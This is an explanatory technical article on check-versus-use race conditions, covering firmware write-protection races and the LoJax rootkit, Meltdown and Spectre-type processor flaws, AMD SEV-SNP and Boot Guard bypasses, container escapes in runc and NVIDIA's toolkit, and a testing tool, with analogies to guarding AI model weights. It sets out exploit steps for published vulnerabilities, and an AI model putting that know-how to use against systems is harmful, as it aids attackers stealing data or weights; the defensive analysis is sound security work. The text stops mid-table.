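CERT/CC notified 13 companies of the flaw on 12 September 2014, but PC owners could learn little from the replies. AMI and Phoenix, which write firmware for PC manufacturers, confirmed that the flaw affected them, as did Lenovo. CERT/CC listed Intel, Apple, Dell, IBM and the firmware company Insyde as not affected. It had no statement from the other five, which included Hewlett-Packard, Sony and Toshiba.

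Some of the "not affected" entries call for caution, including Dell's, which CERT/CC listed without any explanation from the company. In MITRE's 2013 survey, Dell machines never seemed to use the protected-range registers, one of the two settings that stop the race. Dell's status would make sense if its firmware used the other setting, SMM_BWP, but hardly any machines did when MITRE counted in 2014.

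Apple said the issue did not affect its products. Black Hat's *Thunderstrike 2 Sith Strike* (2015), a set of conference slides, shows a Mac mini with both BLE and SMM_BWP turned off. The slides mark some areas of its chip as closed even to SMM. Malware could make any other area writable by setting BIOSWE to 1, and no handler would run to set it back. Apple's answer may have been correct in a narrow sense, since there was no race for an attacker to win.

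### The third bit and the protected ranges

Intel's remedy was a third bit in the same register, SMM_BWP (SMM BIOS write protection), called EISS in newer chipsets. When it is set, the chip's firmware area accepts a write only if BIOSWE is 1 and, according to ESET, all the cores are in SMM.

In the two-core attack, this makes the write at step 2 fail because the second core is still outside SMM, even though BIOSWE is 1. Once that core enters SMM, it runs the firmware's code, not the attacker's. BIOSWE still changes before the handler's check, but the change alone no longer allows a write. A legitimate update has to bring every core into SMM first, which temporarily interrupts all other work on the PC.

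The condition has to require every core to be in SMM. Otherwise, one core could satisfy it by entering SMM while another, still running malware, wrote to the chip. TianoCore made this a rule for firmware code reviewers, who must verify that SMM code never leaves a thread running outside SMM while the flash protection is unlocked.

The SMM_BWP bit closed the grant-before-check race, but it lets any code running in SMM write to the chip. Kallenberg and colleagues counted 495 firmware modules on one Dell laptop, 144 of which had "smm" in their names, and a bug in any of those might let an attacker write to the chip. In 2015 Kovah and Kallenberg reported finding such bugs in several manufacturers' machines. Some SMM routines called code in ordinary memory, where an attacker could replace it with code that would then run in SMM and could write to the chip. Intel replied that it knew of no bugs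 of this kind in its supported products. NCC Group's *A Race to Report a TOCTOU* later described a change-after-check race in Intel's own SMM module for the flash chip, which Intel fixed in November 2022.

Protected-range registers provide a second barrier that does not depend on a handler. Each one covers a range of addresses on the chip and can block writes to it. Eclypsium describes five of them in the flash controller. After setting the ranges, the firmware sets a separate lock bit that prevents any change to them until the PC restarts. Even code in SMM cannot write to a protected range, so a bug in SMM does not open it. In 2013, before anyone had publicly described the race, Kallenberg and colleagues recommended these registers as more robust than BIOSWE and BLE.

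Protected ranges cannot cover an area that the PC has to write to while running, such as the one holding the settings that Secure Boot relies on. A PC could therefore use them for its firmware code and still leave those settings exposed to the race. This is probably why Kovah and Kallenberg marked the effect of Speed Racer on the firmware code as "depends" but marked Secure Boot as defeated.

Updates to a protected area must happen around a restart, before the lock is on again, and attackers can look for a way to run code then. Kovah and Kallenberg describe two attacks of this kind, both also presented in December 2014, that would have failed if the lock had been on. In Thunderstrike, the researcher Trammell Hudson found that Macs loaded small programs from plugged-in devices even during a firmware update, when the chip had to be completely unlocked. A malicious device could therefore use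 the write access granted for the update. The other attack, by Wojtczuk and Kallenberg, relied on some protections also switching off when a PC goes to sleep. A script is supposed to turn them back on as the PC wakes, but an attacker could hijack the script and run code while the chip was still unlocked.

### A misconfigured PC or a flawed lock

Intel did not accept that its chipset was at fault. In its statement to CERT/CC, it called the vulnerability "a misconfiguration of the platform by a platform-specific BIOS implementation", implying that manufacturers had failed to turn on a secure design that already existed. Intel said it had given firmware developers guidance on using SMM for write protection for many years, and had repeated it before the disclosure.

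Kovah and Kallenberg called it an architectural flaw in the hardware and said BLE "can no longer provide any protection". They had surveys of how PC manufacturers had used Intel's options. Of the 5,197 systems in the 2013 survey that required signed updates, 4,779 (92 per cent) relied only on the register with BIOSWE and BLE and did not use protected ranges. In March 2014 MITRE found that 6 of about 10,000 systems used SMM_BWP. According to Butterworth and Kovah, the scans covered all of MITRE and some other organisations, so these were not a random sample of the world's PCs. The large number of Dell machines also skewed the 2013 figure. But even in a badly skewed sample, a widely used setting would be unlikely to appear on only 6 systems in 10,000.

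Intel was right that a PC with SMM_BWP turned on was safe from this race, and that manufacturers could have turned it on. But this was only true of newer chipsets. Intel introduced the bit with a family of chipsets that ESET dates to around 2008, and manufacturers using earlier ones had only protected ranges as an alternative. Intel's argument also does not explain why the chipset offered a lock that failed on any multi-core PC unless the manufacturer turned on a second one. ESET notes that none of these protections was on by default.

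The researchers have the better case on design. A manufacturer could turn on BLE, write a correct handler, test that it reset BIOSWE every time, and still ship a vulnerable PC. Almost nobody in the sample followed the guidance, so a lock that worked without it would have been better.

The mistake persisted after it was disclosed. In June 2015, Kovah and Kallenberg wrote that almost no organisations routinely installed firmware fixes. The two researchers also offered manufacturers a script to find the SMM bugs they had reported, but only two manufacturers asked for it. Eclypsium cites a 2018 vulnerability, CVE-2018-9069, in which systems still failed to turn on SMM_BWP and were open to the same attack. In Eclypsium's *Firmware Security Realizations*, a researcher reports missing write protections on several of his own machines and blames the number of settings that manufacturers have to configure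 correctly in combination.

### The race in an attacker's toolkit

In September 2018 ESET reported the first known case of attackers installing a UEFI rootkit on a victim's PC. A rootkit is malware that hides deep in a system and keeps its access. ESET named this one LoJax and linked it to Sednit, a hacking group also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear. The group mostly targeted government bodies in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe with LoJax.

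The attackers used one tool to copy the firmware from the chip, and another to add the malicious module and write the result back. To reach the hardware they used a driver from a legitimate, freely available utility, which carried a valid digital signature. Before writing, the second tool read the same three bits that the researchers had argued about:

1. If BIOSWE was already 1, it wrote the firmware.
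2. If BIOSWE was 0 and BLE was off, it set BIOSWE to 1 and wrote the firmware.
3. If BLE was on and SMM_BWP was off, it used the race.
4. If SMM_BWP was on, it gave up.

Speed Racer had gone from a conference talk to a working part of an attack tool in less than four years. The tool tried simpler routes first and used the race only on PCs whose manufacturers had turned on the lock but not the remedy. It did not check for protected ranges, which might have blocked its writes on some PCs that otherwise appeared vulnerable.

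ESET found at least one PC whose firmware the attackers had overwritten, but it did not say that they had used the race there. It concluded only that, if they had used the version of the tool it analysed, either the firmware had failed to configure its protections properly or the chipset was too old to have SMM_BWP. Either could be true of a PC where the tool used one of its simpler methods instead of the race. Eclypsium later wrote that LoJax had exploited the vulnerability in the wild, which goes further than ESET's evidence. ESET established that the attackers' tool could exploit the race, and that it would have failed on a modern PC with the protections set correctly.

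Secure Boot would not have stopped the attack, because it treats the contents of the flash chip as trustworthy and checks only code loaded from elsewhere. ESET wrote that Intel Boot Guard, which has its root of trust in the hardware and became available in 2013, would have kept the PC from starting after the firmware had changed. Such a check keeps the altered code from running but doesn't prevent the write, so the owner is still left with a PC that won't start. ESET said that removing LoJax required rewriting the chip with clean firmware or, if that was not possible, replacing the motherboard.

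## Processors and firmware that act before permission is settled, 2018 to 2026

Speed Racer worked because one core could write to the firmware chip while another ran the check. From at least 2010, Intel processors had a similar race inside a single core whenever a program tried to read forbidden memory. They fetched the data and computed with it before the refusal took effect. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) showed that an ordinary program could use this to read passwords and other secrets from memory the operating system had closed to it.

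### How Meltdown reads a forbidden byte

For each running program, the processor uses a map of memory to find where each address leads and check whether the program may use it. Before Meltdown, operating systems usually put the kernel's memory into every program's map and marked it as off limits. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) describes this as a way to gain speed, because the processor could keep the kernel's entries when it switched between programs. On Linux and Apple's OS X, the kernel's part of the map covered all the machine's physical memory, including other programs' data.

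The off-limits mark was not enough because modern processors do not run instructions strictly in order. Fetching data from memory is slow, so a processor starts later instructions as soon as their inputs arrive, then makes the results official in the program's order. If an earlier instruction turns out to be forbidden, the processor raises an exception, an error that normally ends the program, and discards the results of every instruction after it.

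Meltdown uses the time before the exception:

1. The attacker's program asks for one byte of kernel memory. The processor fetches the byte, although the program has no right to it.
2. The next instructions use the byte's value, a number from 0 to 255, to pick one of 256 pages in an array that belongs to the attacker. They read from that page, which puts part of it in the cache.
3. The processor raises the exception and discards the results, but it leaves the cache as it is.
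4. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 pages. One comes back much faster than the rest, and its number is the secret byte.

In a simplified demonstration with the value 84, only page 84 came back quickly.

This is a grant-before-check race for a right to read. The processor looks up the permission while it fetches the byte, but enforces the result only when the instruction completes. The program can never read the forbidden byte from a register, so the processor's official rules are not broken. Those rules do not cover the cache, however, so the clean-up leaves a trace there. By inference, a developer who revoked an export right could make the same kind of mistake by deleting the file at its destination but missing a copy left in a backup or a temporary folder along the way.

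A forbidden read normally crashes the program that makes it, but Lipp and colleagues found several ways around this penalty. The attacker's program can start a second process, let that one make the read and crash, and time the cache from the first process. It can also catch the exception the read causes and carry on. Some Intel processors have a feature called TSX that undoes a group of instructions if one of them fails, and a forbidden read inside such a group causes no exception. Locking an account after a refused export request would be just as weak a penalty if the attacker could file the next request from another account.

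The attacker also loses some of the races. The processor appears to zero the forbidden byte as part of refusing the read, and if this happens early enough, the next instructions use the zero. The attack code reads again until it gets a nonzero value or the exception arrives.

With TSX, the attack read up to 503 kilobytes a second, with 0.02 per cent of the data wrong. Without it, the speed was 123 kilobytes a second. Lipp and colleagues recovered passwords saved in the Firefox browser, and from inside a container (an isolated package of software that shares its host's kernel) they read the memory of other containers on the same machine. They could not make the full attack work on AMD or Arm processors. The simplified demonstration did work there, so those processors also ran instructions that came after a forbidden one. The researchers suggested that their code might have been too slow to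 win the race.

### Making the check faster or removing the target

The direct fix is to finish the permission check before fetching anything. Lipp and colleagues wrote that this would prevent Meltdown but add significant overhead, because every read from memory would have to wait for its check. They said turning off out-of-order execution would have a "devastating" effect on performance.

They preferred a hardware change that would make the check almost instant. The kernel would always occupy the upper half of the address range and programs the lower half. The processor could then tell from the address alone whether a program was asking for kernel memory, without looking up a permission, and they expected little loss of performance. By inference, an export switch could refuse some requests just as quickly, using only the information in the request. A rule that certain accounts may never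 export weights needs no reviewer, so there is no wait that would tempt anyone to grant access early.

New hardware would not help existing machines, so operating system makers changed the memory maps. They gave the kernel and the programs separate maps, an arrangement called kernel page-table isolation (KPTI) on Linux. The program's map leaves out nearly all of the kernel's memory, so the processor has no data to fetch from a forbidden address. Researchers had designed this method, originally named KAISER, before anyone disclosed Meltdown, to stop programs from working out where the kernel was in memory. Lipp and colleagues tested it on Linux and found that it stopped the leak. A few kilobytes of kernel memory have to stay in the program's map because the processor needs them to handle interrupts. They hold no passwords, but might reveal where other parts of the kernel are.

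KPTI makes the processor change maps when a program calls the kernel and again when the call returns, which the shared map had made unnecessary. This slows programs that constantly ask the kernel for files or network data more than programs that calculate for a long time between calls.

With KPTI, an affected chip still runs ahead of its permission checks, but a program can no longer use this to reach valuable data. By inference, a weight store could gain similar protection if ordinary sessions had no network route to the weights. A permission switch that opened too early would then expose much less.

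### A prediction with the wrong label

KPTI does not stop Spectre, a related family of attacks also made public in 2018. One variant, Spectre v2, exploits jumps in a program whose destination the processor must first compute or fetch. Instead of waiting, the processor starts running code at a likely destination, which its branch predictor supplies based on earlier jumps. An attacker who fills the predictor with misleading entries can make the kernel briefly run a piece of its own code that reads a secret and leaves a trace in the cache. The processor discards the results when it finds the real destination, but the trace remains, as in Meltdown.

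Modern processors defend against this by labelling each prediction with a privilege level, so that the kernel does not follow predictions from ordinary programs. They also offer a barrier command that clears old predictions when the processor switches between users' work.

On recent Intel processors the label could be wrong. Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi (2025), in *Branch Privilege Injection*, found that the predictor records a jump only after a delay. If the attacker's program makes a jump and immediately calls the kernel, the processor may already be in kernel mode when the predictor records the jump, so the prediction gets a kernel label. The delay lasts a few nanoseconds, according to ETH Board's *ETH Zurich researchers discover new security vulnerability in Intel processors*. To test the effect of timing, Rüegge and colleagues added instructions that only use up time. The more they added,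 the more predictions got the user's privilege instead of the kernel's.

The processor labels the prediction before anyone uses it but takes the privilege level from the wrong moment, so this does not fit neatly into either kind of race. A queue for weight exports would have the same fault if it gave each job the rights of whoever was logged in when the job reached the front, instead of the rights of the person who submitted it.

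The team found three versions of the flaw. An ordinary program could plant predictions for the kernel, a virtual machine could plant them for the software that manages it, and some predictions survived the barrier. The team tested six Intel desktop processors, from the Core i9-9900K to the Core i7-14700K, and the ETH Board says all Intel processors since 2018 are affected. On a Core i7-13700K with the default protections of a current Linux system, the attack read arbitrary kernel memory at 5.6 kibibytes (about 5,700 bytes) a second. It could also read the file that holds the system's hashed passwords.

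In May 2025 Intel released a microcode update, which changes the processor's internal instructions. The ETH team confirmed that it stopped the techniques they had used to detect the flaw. In a statement quoted in HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short*, they said it slowed Alder Lake, Intel's 12th generation of Core processors, by up to 2.7 per cent. Software alternatives slowed processors by between 1.6 per cent on Coffee Lake Refresh and 8.3 per cent on Rocket Lake. Because the 1.6 per cent comes from a different processor, it does not show that software fixes are faster than the microcode. When the team ranked the fixes, the microcode slowed the machine least. The processor setting IPRED_DIS_S came second, and retpoline, which rewrites the risky jumps as another kind of instruction, came third.

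Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown, with standard benchmark results within normal run-to-run variation. It warns that tests made of back-to-back kernel calls are artificial. The ETH team used UnixBench and lmbench, two test suites that include small operations of this kind, so both results may be right for what they measured. Intel also said it knew of no real-world attacks using this class of flaws, and its *2025.2 IPU* (2025) rates the severity as medium.

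### Cleaning the predictor too early

Other defences against Spectre v2 clean the predictor before the kernel relies on it. *TONTOU*, by Trujillo and Yan, attacks the gap between the cleaning and the use, which is a change-after-check race. An ordinary program can set a timer to go off while the kernel is running. If it goes off just after the cleaning, the kernel stops to handle it, and the jumps it makes while doing so put new entries in the predictor before it resumes its work.

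The gap is sometimes only a few instructions long. Trujillo and Yan improved their chances by setting off more timers and by pushing those instructions out of the cache, so the processor had to wait for them. Borisov and colleagues had slowed their victim in much the same way 20 years earlier.

The complete attack worked on AMD's older Zen 2 processors, though slowly, at 5.47 bytes a second. It found the password file within 18 minutes in 5 of 10 attempts. Trujillo and Yan told AMD and Intel in February 2026, and both confirmed the underlying behaviour. AMD planned a kernel change, but Intel did not consider a fix necessary, because whether an attack is practical "depends on many factors". That describes the experiment fairly, but a better way to slow the victim could raise the success rate.

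How much an attacker can steal with these techniques depends on their speed. The times below assume the highest speed reported for each attack and exclude the search for the right place in memory. The 2 terabytes is the size of the fictional developer's weights in the earlier examples.

| Attack | Reported speed | Time to read 4 kilobytes | Time to read 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | 503 kilobytes a second | 8 milliseconds | 46 days |
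| Branch Privilege Injection | 5.6 kibibytes a second | 0.7 seconds | 11 years |
| Trujillo and Yan's attack | 5.47 bytes a second | 12 minutes | more than 11,000 years |

Nobody has reported using any of them against model weights. Judging by these numbers, the weights themselves would probably be a poor target. An attacker could instead steal a password or cryptographic key, possibly smaller than 4 kilobytes, that opens the weight store, and then export the weights at full network speed.

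### Protection that starts late

Some protections must be set up each time a machine starts, and the machine is exposed if anything else can act before setup finishes. Researchers reported two such gaps in 2025.

The first case concerns confidential virtual machines, which cloud customers can rent if they do not want to rely on the cloud company's honesty. AMD designed its version, SEV-SNP, to protect a customer's data even from the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google use SEV-SNP. It depends on a table, the RMP, that records who owns each page of memory. The processor's main cores check the table before they write to memory. Some of the table's entries protect the memory that the table itself occupies.

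These entries cannot protect the table while the server is still creating it. A separate security processor on the chip fills in the table, and two temporary barriers are meant to keep the main cores from interfering, one at the cores and one at the memory controller, which handles all traffic to main memory. Schlüter and Shinde (2025) found in *RMPocalypse* that the barrier at the cores was missing.

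They reached this conclusion by elimination. While the security processor set up the table, a program on a main core kept writing the value 4 over its first entry, and the 4 was still there at the end. When the writes bypassed the cache and went straight to memory, the 4 did not survive, so the barrier at the memory controller was working. They then cleared the cores' stored permissions in case these were out of date. This made no difference, which left a missing barrier as the explanation.

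An attacker who controls the hypervisor can exploit this as follows:

1. The hypervisor asks the security processor to create the table. The barrier at the memory controller goes up.
2. A main core writes a false entry. Nothing at the core stops it, so the entry goes into the core's cache, but the barrier keeps it from reaching main memory.
3. The security processor finishes the table, switches on the normal checks and takes the barrier down.
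4. The attacker makes the cache send its contents to main memory, and the false entry replaces the real one.

The full protection is running by step 4, but its checks apply when a core tries to write, and this write got past the core in step 2. By inference, an export system could have the same weakness if someone could queue a transfer while the switch was open and the queue kept sending after the switch closed. Revoking a right has to include cancelling any work already started under it.

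An attacker who falsifies just one entry, the one protecting the page of the table that contains it, can then write to the rest of that page, then to the neighbouring pages, and eventually to the whole table. Schlüter and Shinde used this to inject code into a protected machine and to turn on a debugging mode that exposes its contents. They also forged attestation reports, which customers use to verify that a machine's protections are in place. They confirmed the flaw on three generations of AMD server processors, Zen 3 to Zen 5. The Hacker News (2025) reports that, according to the researchers, the theft of secrets succeeded every time.

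AMD acknowledged the flaw and described it as a race condition during initialisation, with a severity of 5.9 out of 10. GCVE's *CVE-2025-0033* (2025) classifies it as improper access control. The second label is more informative because the attacker needs little luck. The hypervisor decides when initialisation starts and can start its writing program first. An attack requires administrator rights on the server. That would normally make a flaw less serious, but SEV-SNP exists to protect customers from people with those rights.

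The other gap was in motherboards for ordinary PCs. Devices such as network cards can read and write memory without going through the processor, and a component called the IOMMU restricts which parts of it they can reach. In December 2025, CERT/CC's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025) warned that some firmware reported this protection as active when it had failed to set up the IOMMU correctly. SecurityWeek explains that the IOMMU started working properly only at the end of the boot process. Until then, someone with physical access could plug in a malicious device that read the PC's memory or planted code in it before the operating system's defences had loaded.

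ASRock, Asus, Gigabyte and MSI confirmed that some of their motherboards had the flaw, and more than a dozen other companies had not yet given CERT/CC a clear answer. Manufacturers released firmware updates to correct the start-up sequence and enforce the protection throughout it, although The Hacker News lists one AMD chipset series whose fix would come only in early 2026.

A PC owner who checked the protection's status would have seen it listed as on before it took effect, and software that waited for that status before doing something sensitive would have run unprotected. The forged attestation reports on AMD servers were more serious because an attacker could produce false assurance at will. A developer should therefore be careful with a status page that shows the export switch as closed. By inference, it is safer to attempt a forbidden transfer and see whether it fails, during start-up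 and just after a settings change as well as in normal running.

### Checked code and checked data that change

Finishing the check first would have closed the gaps that Meltdown and RMPocalypse exploited, but it was not enough to protect Intel Boot Guard. Boot Guard verifies the manufacturer's signature on the first block of firmware before the processor runs it, and ESET said the feature would have kept a PC infected with LoJax from starting. A researcher writing on pbx.sh found a way to replace the code after Boot Guard had verified it.

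A safe way to check data is to copy it somewhere protected, check the copy and then use that copy. Boot Guard did this indirectly. A PC's main memory does not work yet when Boot Guard runs, so the checking code sets the processor's cache to keep everything it reads. Reading the firmware to check its signature therefore also copies it into the cache, and the processor runs it from there. Changing the flash chip's contents after that has no effect, because the processor is no longer reading from the chip.

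Later code could end this protection without anyone noticing. Once main memory was ready, the firmware routinely turned off the caches. The processor then fetched its next instructions from the flash chip again, and this time nothing checked them.

The researcher found the flaw by recording traffic between the chip and the rest of the PC and looking for an address that the processor read more than once. On a Lenovo T460 laptop, a small circuit let the genuine chip respond during the signature check, switched to a second chip containing malicious code, and then switched back. The laptop started normally, and its measurements of its own start-up code showed no sign of tampering. Trammell Hudson, who had presented Thunderstrike, discovered the flaw independently and helped turn the circuit into a device that an attacker could clip on.

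Intel now requires the firmware to move all its code and data into main memory, then mark the flash area as absent from the memory map. The second step is needed only because programmers can miss a reference to the flash chip. Such a reference now causes an error instead of fetching unchecked code, so the design fails closed.

Copying data into protected memory prevents a race only if the program then checks the copy it will use. NCC Group found that the Intel SMM module for the flash chip checked the wrong one. Software outside SMM passes requests to the module through a shared memory buffer, which an attacker can change at any time. The module copied each request into protected memory, as TianoCore recommends, but then checked the addresses and lengths in the shared buffer and used the unchecked values in its copy.

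An attacker could put a dangerous length in the buffer, wait for the module to copy it, and replace it with a harmless one before the check. The module would then approve the harmless value but use the dangerous one. It also reread the location for its results from the shared buffer at the end, which gave the attacker another chance to make a change. An attacker could use these flaws to corrupt SMM's protected memory and control the code that runs there. Most of the module's other commands had similar problems. Intel's engineers had already found the flaw when NCC Group reported it.

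TianoCore warns that an attacker could change such a buffer from another processor thread. NCC Group first assumed something similar but later corrected its account, because the other cores must wait while SMM handles a request and so cannot change the buffer at the right moment. A device with direct memory access does not have to wait, so NCC Group concluded that probably only such a device could exploit the flaw.

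## Races in containers, access tokens and AI agents, 2021 to 2026

Some container software has the same weakness as the old setuid programs. It checks a path, and the kernel then looks the path up again. Many companies run AI models in containers. A survey by CNCF (2026), the foundation behind the container system Kubernetes, found that 66 per cent of organisations hosting generative AI models used Kubernetes to run them.

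An attacker who breaks out of a container can reach the host's files. Those may include model weights, because a container that runs a model has to load the weights from somewhere. In its account of an NVIDIA flaw that was not a race, the cloud security company Wiz warned that when customers share graphics processors (GPUs), one who escapes from a container could steal the others' proprietary models.

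### Swapping a folder while runc mounts it

Docker and Kubernetes commonly use a program called runc to create containers. To give a container access to a folder, runc mounts it, which makes the folder's contents appear at a chosen place in the container's file tree. The vulnerable versions checked that this place was inside the container, then passed its path to mount(), a system call that looks up the path again.

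Sarai (2021), in *CVE-2021-30465*, a notice from one of runc's maintainers, explains how an attacker could use the gap on Kubernetes:

1. The attacker runs code in one container and has Kubernetes start another that shares a volume (a storage folder) with it.
2. runc checks the place for one of the new container's mounts and finds an ordinary folder in the shared volume.
3. The attacker's code swaps that folder for a symbolic link to the host folder where Kubernetes keeps the volumes.
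4. runc mounts a folder that the attacker controls. Because of the link, this folder now covers the real volume folder, though only from the new container's point of view.
5. runc looks for the next volume by name. In the attacker's folder, that name is a link to the top of the host's file tree, so runc mounts the host's whole file system into the container.

The attack works because a later mount relies on the result of an earlier, misplaced one. The swap alone gains the attacker nothing, because the misplaced mount does not appear on the host. A human reviewer would have seen a slightly odd arrangement of volumes but no request for the host's files.

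Sarai knew of no workaround other than installing the fixed version. Stricter container settings could limit what an attacker did after escaping but did not stop the escape. Etienne Champetier, who discovered the flaw, demonstrated it by starting 19 containers while four loops kept swapping the folder. According to Naeem and Henry, a smaller set-up had always failed, but six of the 19 containers escaped.

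### NVIDIA's toolkit and an incomplete fix

Many AI companies use NVIDIA's Container Toolkit to give containers access to GPUs. The toolkit runs with the host's rights while a container starts, before the container's main security restrictions are in place. Wiz found that an attacker who supplied the container's contents could make the toolkit mount the host's files (CVE-2024-0132).

The toolkit looked in a folder inside the container for certain NVIDIA library files, resolved their paths, and then mounted them one by one in the container's main library folder. The attack used two names, which can be called A and B:

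1. The toolkit finds A, a directory, and B, an ordinary file. Both paths stay inside the container.
2. The toolkit mounts A. The attacker has made its destination a link back to the original folder, so A's contents now cover that folder.
3. The toolkit mounts B by name. The name now leads to an entry inside A, which is a link to the top of the host's file tree.

The toolkit's own work at step 2 changed what it had checked at step 1, so the attacker did not need a second program or lucky timing, and making each step faster would not have helped. By inference, a job that exports several files could fail in the same way if sending one file could change where the next file's name pointed.

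The host's files appeared in the container as read-only, which would not stop a thief from copying weights. Wiz also found a way to change files, because a read-only mount does not block Unix sockets, which programs on one machine use to communicate. The researchers used Docker's socket to start a new container with full rights over the host, which turned their read access into write access. Several cloud providers were vulnerable, and in some cases the attack could take over an entire Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers.

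NVIDIA's fix in September 2024 restricted mounts whose source was a symbolic link. Yupeng (2025) disclosed a way around it in *CVE-2025-23359* in February 2025 and credited Lei Wang with the discovery. The bypass used a real race, in which the toolkit checked a library file in a folder that two containers shared, and the attacker swapped the file for a link before the toolkit mounted it. The attacker again gained read-only access to the host's directories.

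INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw 8.3 out of 10 for severity and says it affected the toolkit's default configuration. Trend Micro's *NVIDIA AIツールキットの脆弱性「CVE-2024-0132」と「CVE-2025-23359」* warned that attackers could exploit the two flaws to steal an organisation's own AI models, though the warning does not describe an actual theft.

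Version 1.17.4 of the toolkit leaves out the dangerous mount unless an administrator enables it, which Wiz advises against in production. Naeem and Henry tested version 1.18.0 with the mount enabled and found that it was still vulnerable, so the new default protected most users but did not fix the race.

### Pausing the call to test for a race

Naeem and Henry's testing tool, Chronos, lets a single attempt show whether a race exists. It uses a Linux feature that pauses a program at a system call until a supervising program releases it. A test of the runc flaw has five steps:

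1. runc checks the destination folder and calls mount().
2. Linux pauses the call before looking up the path.
3. A helper program, which has only the rights a real attacker would have, swaps the folder for a link to a marked folder that belongs to root.
4. Chronos confirms that the swap is complete and releases the call.
5. Chronos looks at where the mount landed.

If it landed on the marked folder, Chronos labels the version vulnerable. If it landed on the original folder despite the swap, Chronos labels the version fixed. When evidence is missing or contradictory, the verdict is "indeterminate".

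Without the pause, the attack on runc succeeded in 603 of 2,000 runs. In another 685, runc rejected the swapped mount, and in the remaining 712 the attacker lost the race. The median window was at most 27.9 microseconds, and in 90% of runs the window measured between 14.4 and 53.4 microseconds. With the pause, the attack succeeded in all 100 runs. In all 50 runs of the repaired version, the mount reached the correct folder.

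An attacker cannot pause runc in this way, so the 100 successes prove that the flaw exists but do not measure how easy it is to exploit. Without the pause, the success rate in Naeem and Henry's experiments with the same flaw ranged from 8 to 94 per cent, depending on the set-up. The highest figure came from attacking 19 containers at once on a cloud machine. The table shows how other vulnerable programs compared.

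| Program | Successes without the pause | Successes with the pause |
|---|---|---|
| runc (CVE-2021-30465) | 603 of 2,000 | 100 of 100 |
| rpm 4.18.0, which installs software packages | 17 of 100 | 10 of 10 |
| NVIDIA's toolkit (CVE-2025-23359) | 31 of 200 | 10 of 10 |
| chrony, which keeps a computer's clock accurate | 1 in 1,200 | 10 of 10 |
| Cyrus, a mail server | 0 of 200 | 10 of 10 |

Someone who tested Cyrus with 200 ordinary attacks would have wrongly concluded that it was safe. The formula from the Unix races gives the number of failed attempts needed to bring the chance of having missed a real flaw below 5 per cent. A tester needs nine at runc's 30 per cent success rate and about 3,600 at chrony's rate, which is uncertain because it is based on one success.

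Naeem and Henry compared Chronos with two simpler tests that checked only whether the attack had an effect. Over 3,061 recorded runs, the simpler tests wrongly classified a vulnerable version as fixed 902 and 862 times, and Chronos never did. In 800 of those runs, the swap had not taken effect before the mount, so the attack could not have worked. A refused mount is not reliable evidence of a fix either, since the vulnerable runc refused the mount in about a third of the natural runs.

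Wrong verdicts are costly when developers search a program's history for the change that repaired a flaw. They test a version in the middle of the range and continue with the half that must contain the change, so one false "fixed" sends them into the wrong half. Naeem and Henry derived a lower limit on the number of natural attacks such a search needs. By their formula, finding one change among 19 with 95 per cent accuracy takes about 3.75 bits of information. At the success rate of 20.4 per cent that they measured in one set of searches, each attack supplies at most 0.116 bits, so the average number of attacks must be at least

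3.75 / 0.116 ≈ 32

Chronos needed six trials. For a rarer runc flaw, Chronos needed seven attempts, while two search methods based on natural attacks needed medians of 475 and 398.

Chronos cannot find a race that nobody has thought of, because a person has to specify which call to pause and what the attacker changes. The result applies only to that call in that configuration. If a later version makes the same mistake in a different call, Chronos may miss it.

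This suggests that a developer could test an export switch in a similar way. For a grant-before-check race, the tester should hold back the reviewer's decision, rather than pause the use, and then try to send a dummy file. If any of the file leaves, the switch opens too early, no matter how quickly reviewers normally answer.

### Fixes that missed a path

Naeem and Henry tested 22 repairs against the attack each was written to stop, and all 22 worked. For 14 repairs, they also looked for other places where the repaired program still used a file by name, and moved the attack there. Twelve of the 14 stopped the attack, and the two that failed were in chrony and rpm.

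The flaw in chrony is in a control tool that administrators run as root. The tool creates a socket and changes its permissions, and an attacker who already controls chrony's service account can redirect that change to another file. According to the release notes for version 4.8, published in August 2025, that version reduced the danger. Chronos found versions 4.8 and 4.9 vulnerable in every trial, although security settings on some systems can block the attack. The maintainer has proposed a further fix that passed all ten trials, but no release included it when Naeem and Henry wrote.

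An attacker who owned a folder where the program rpm installed files could redirect its permission changes in much the same way. Version 4.18.0 fixed most of the code by using descriptors, but it missed the case where an upgrade leaves a file's contents unchanged. In the test, rpm let every user read and write a root-owned file that only root could use before. The US National Vulnerability Database listed the flaw as fixed in 4.18.0, and the Linux distribution Debian listed its own package as fixed although it had the same gap. Version 4.18.1 fixed the remaining gap.

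The fix for the runc race stopped attackers from swapping the folder, but it also undid an earlier fix against links planted in a container's contents. Security advisories did not list the reopened flaw until 21 months later. A developer who tested the new version only against the folder swap would have missed this flaw.

The same could happen to a store of weights, though this is an inference. A team might fix the usual export path but forget the one that retries failed transfers. The team would need to test every route by which weights can leave, and repeat the old attacks after each change.

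### Why "enable, then verify" fails the test

Chronos judges a program by what it does at the moment of use. Its rule, which Naeem and Henry call a contract, is that the use may rely only on authority that an earlier check granted. A program can meet the contract by holding on to the object it checked, looking up the path again under the same restrictions, or refusing the request. A program that detects a wrong mount afterwards and stops has still broken the contract.

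An "enable, then verify" design produces a grant-before-check race. Applying the contract to this design takes a short inference. Until the check finishes, no earlier check has granted any authority, so every use in that interval breaks the contract, even if the check later passes. Most of those uses would be harmless, but the system had no way to determine that when it allowed them.

Naeem and Henry accept that a different contract could be based on what the program finally exposes, provided the same contract applies to the old and new versions. This could be reasonable for writes. A system could give an engineer early write access to a separate area, then check the new weights there before any model used them. An export offers no such later opportunity for a check.

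### One refresh token, redeemed twice

Many online services grant temporary access with tokens, strings of characters that a program presents with its requests. Under OAuth, a common standard, an access token expires quickly, but the program can exchange a longer-lived refresh token for a new access token without another login. In stricter systems, each refresh token works only once, and the server supplies a replacement with each exchange. If a used refresh token is presented again, someone has probably copied it, and under OAuth's security guidance the server should then cancel every token descended from it.

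Better Auth, an open-source login library, did not enforce single use of a token when two requests arrived together. Its server read the token's record, checked it, marked it revoked and issued new tokens in separate steps.

| Step | Request A | Request B | Record of the refresh token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Server reads and checks the record | | Valid |
| 2 | | Server reads and checks the record | Valid |
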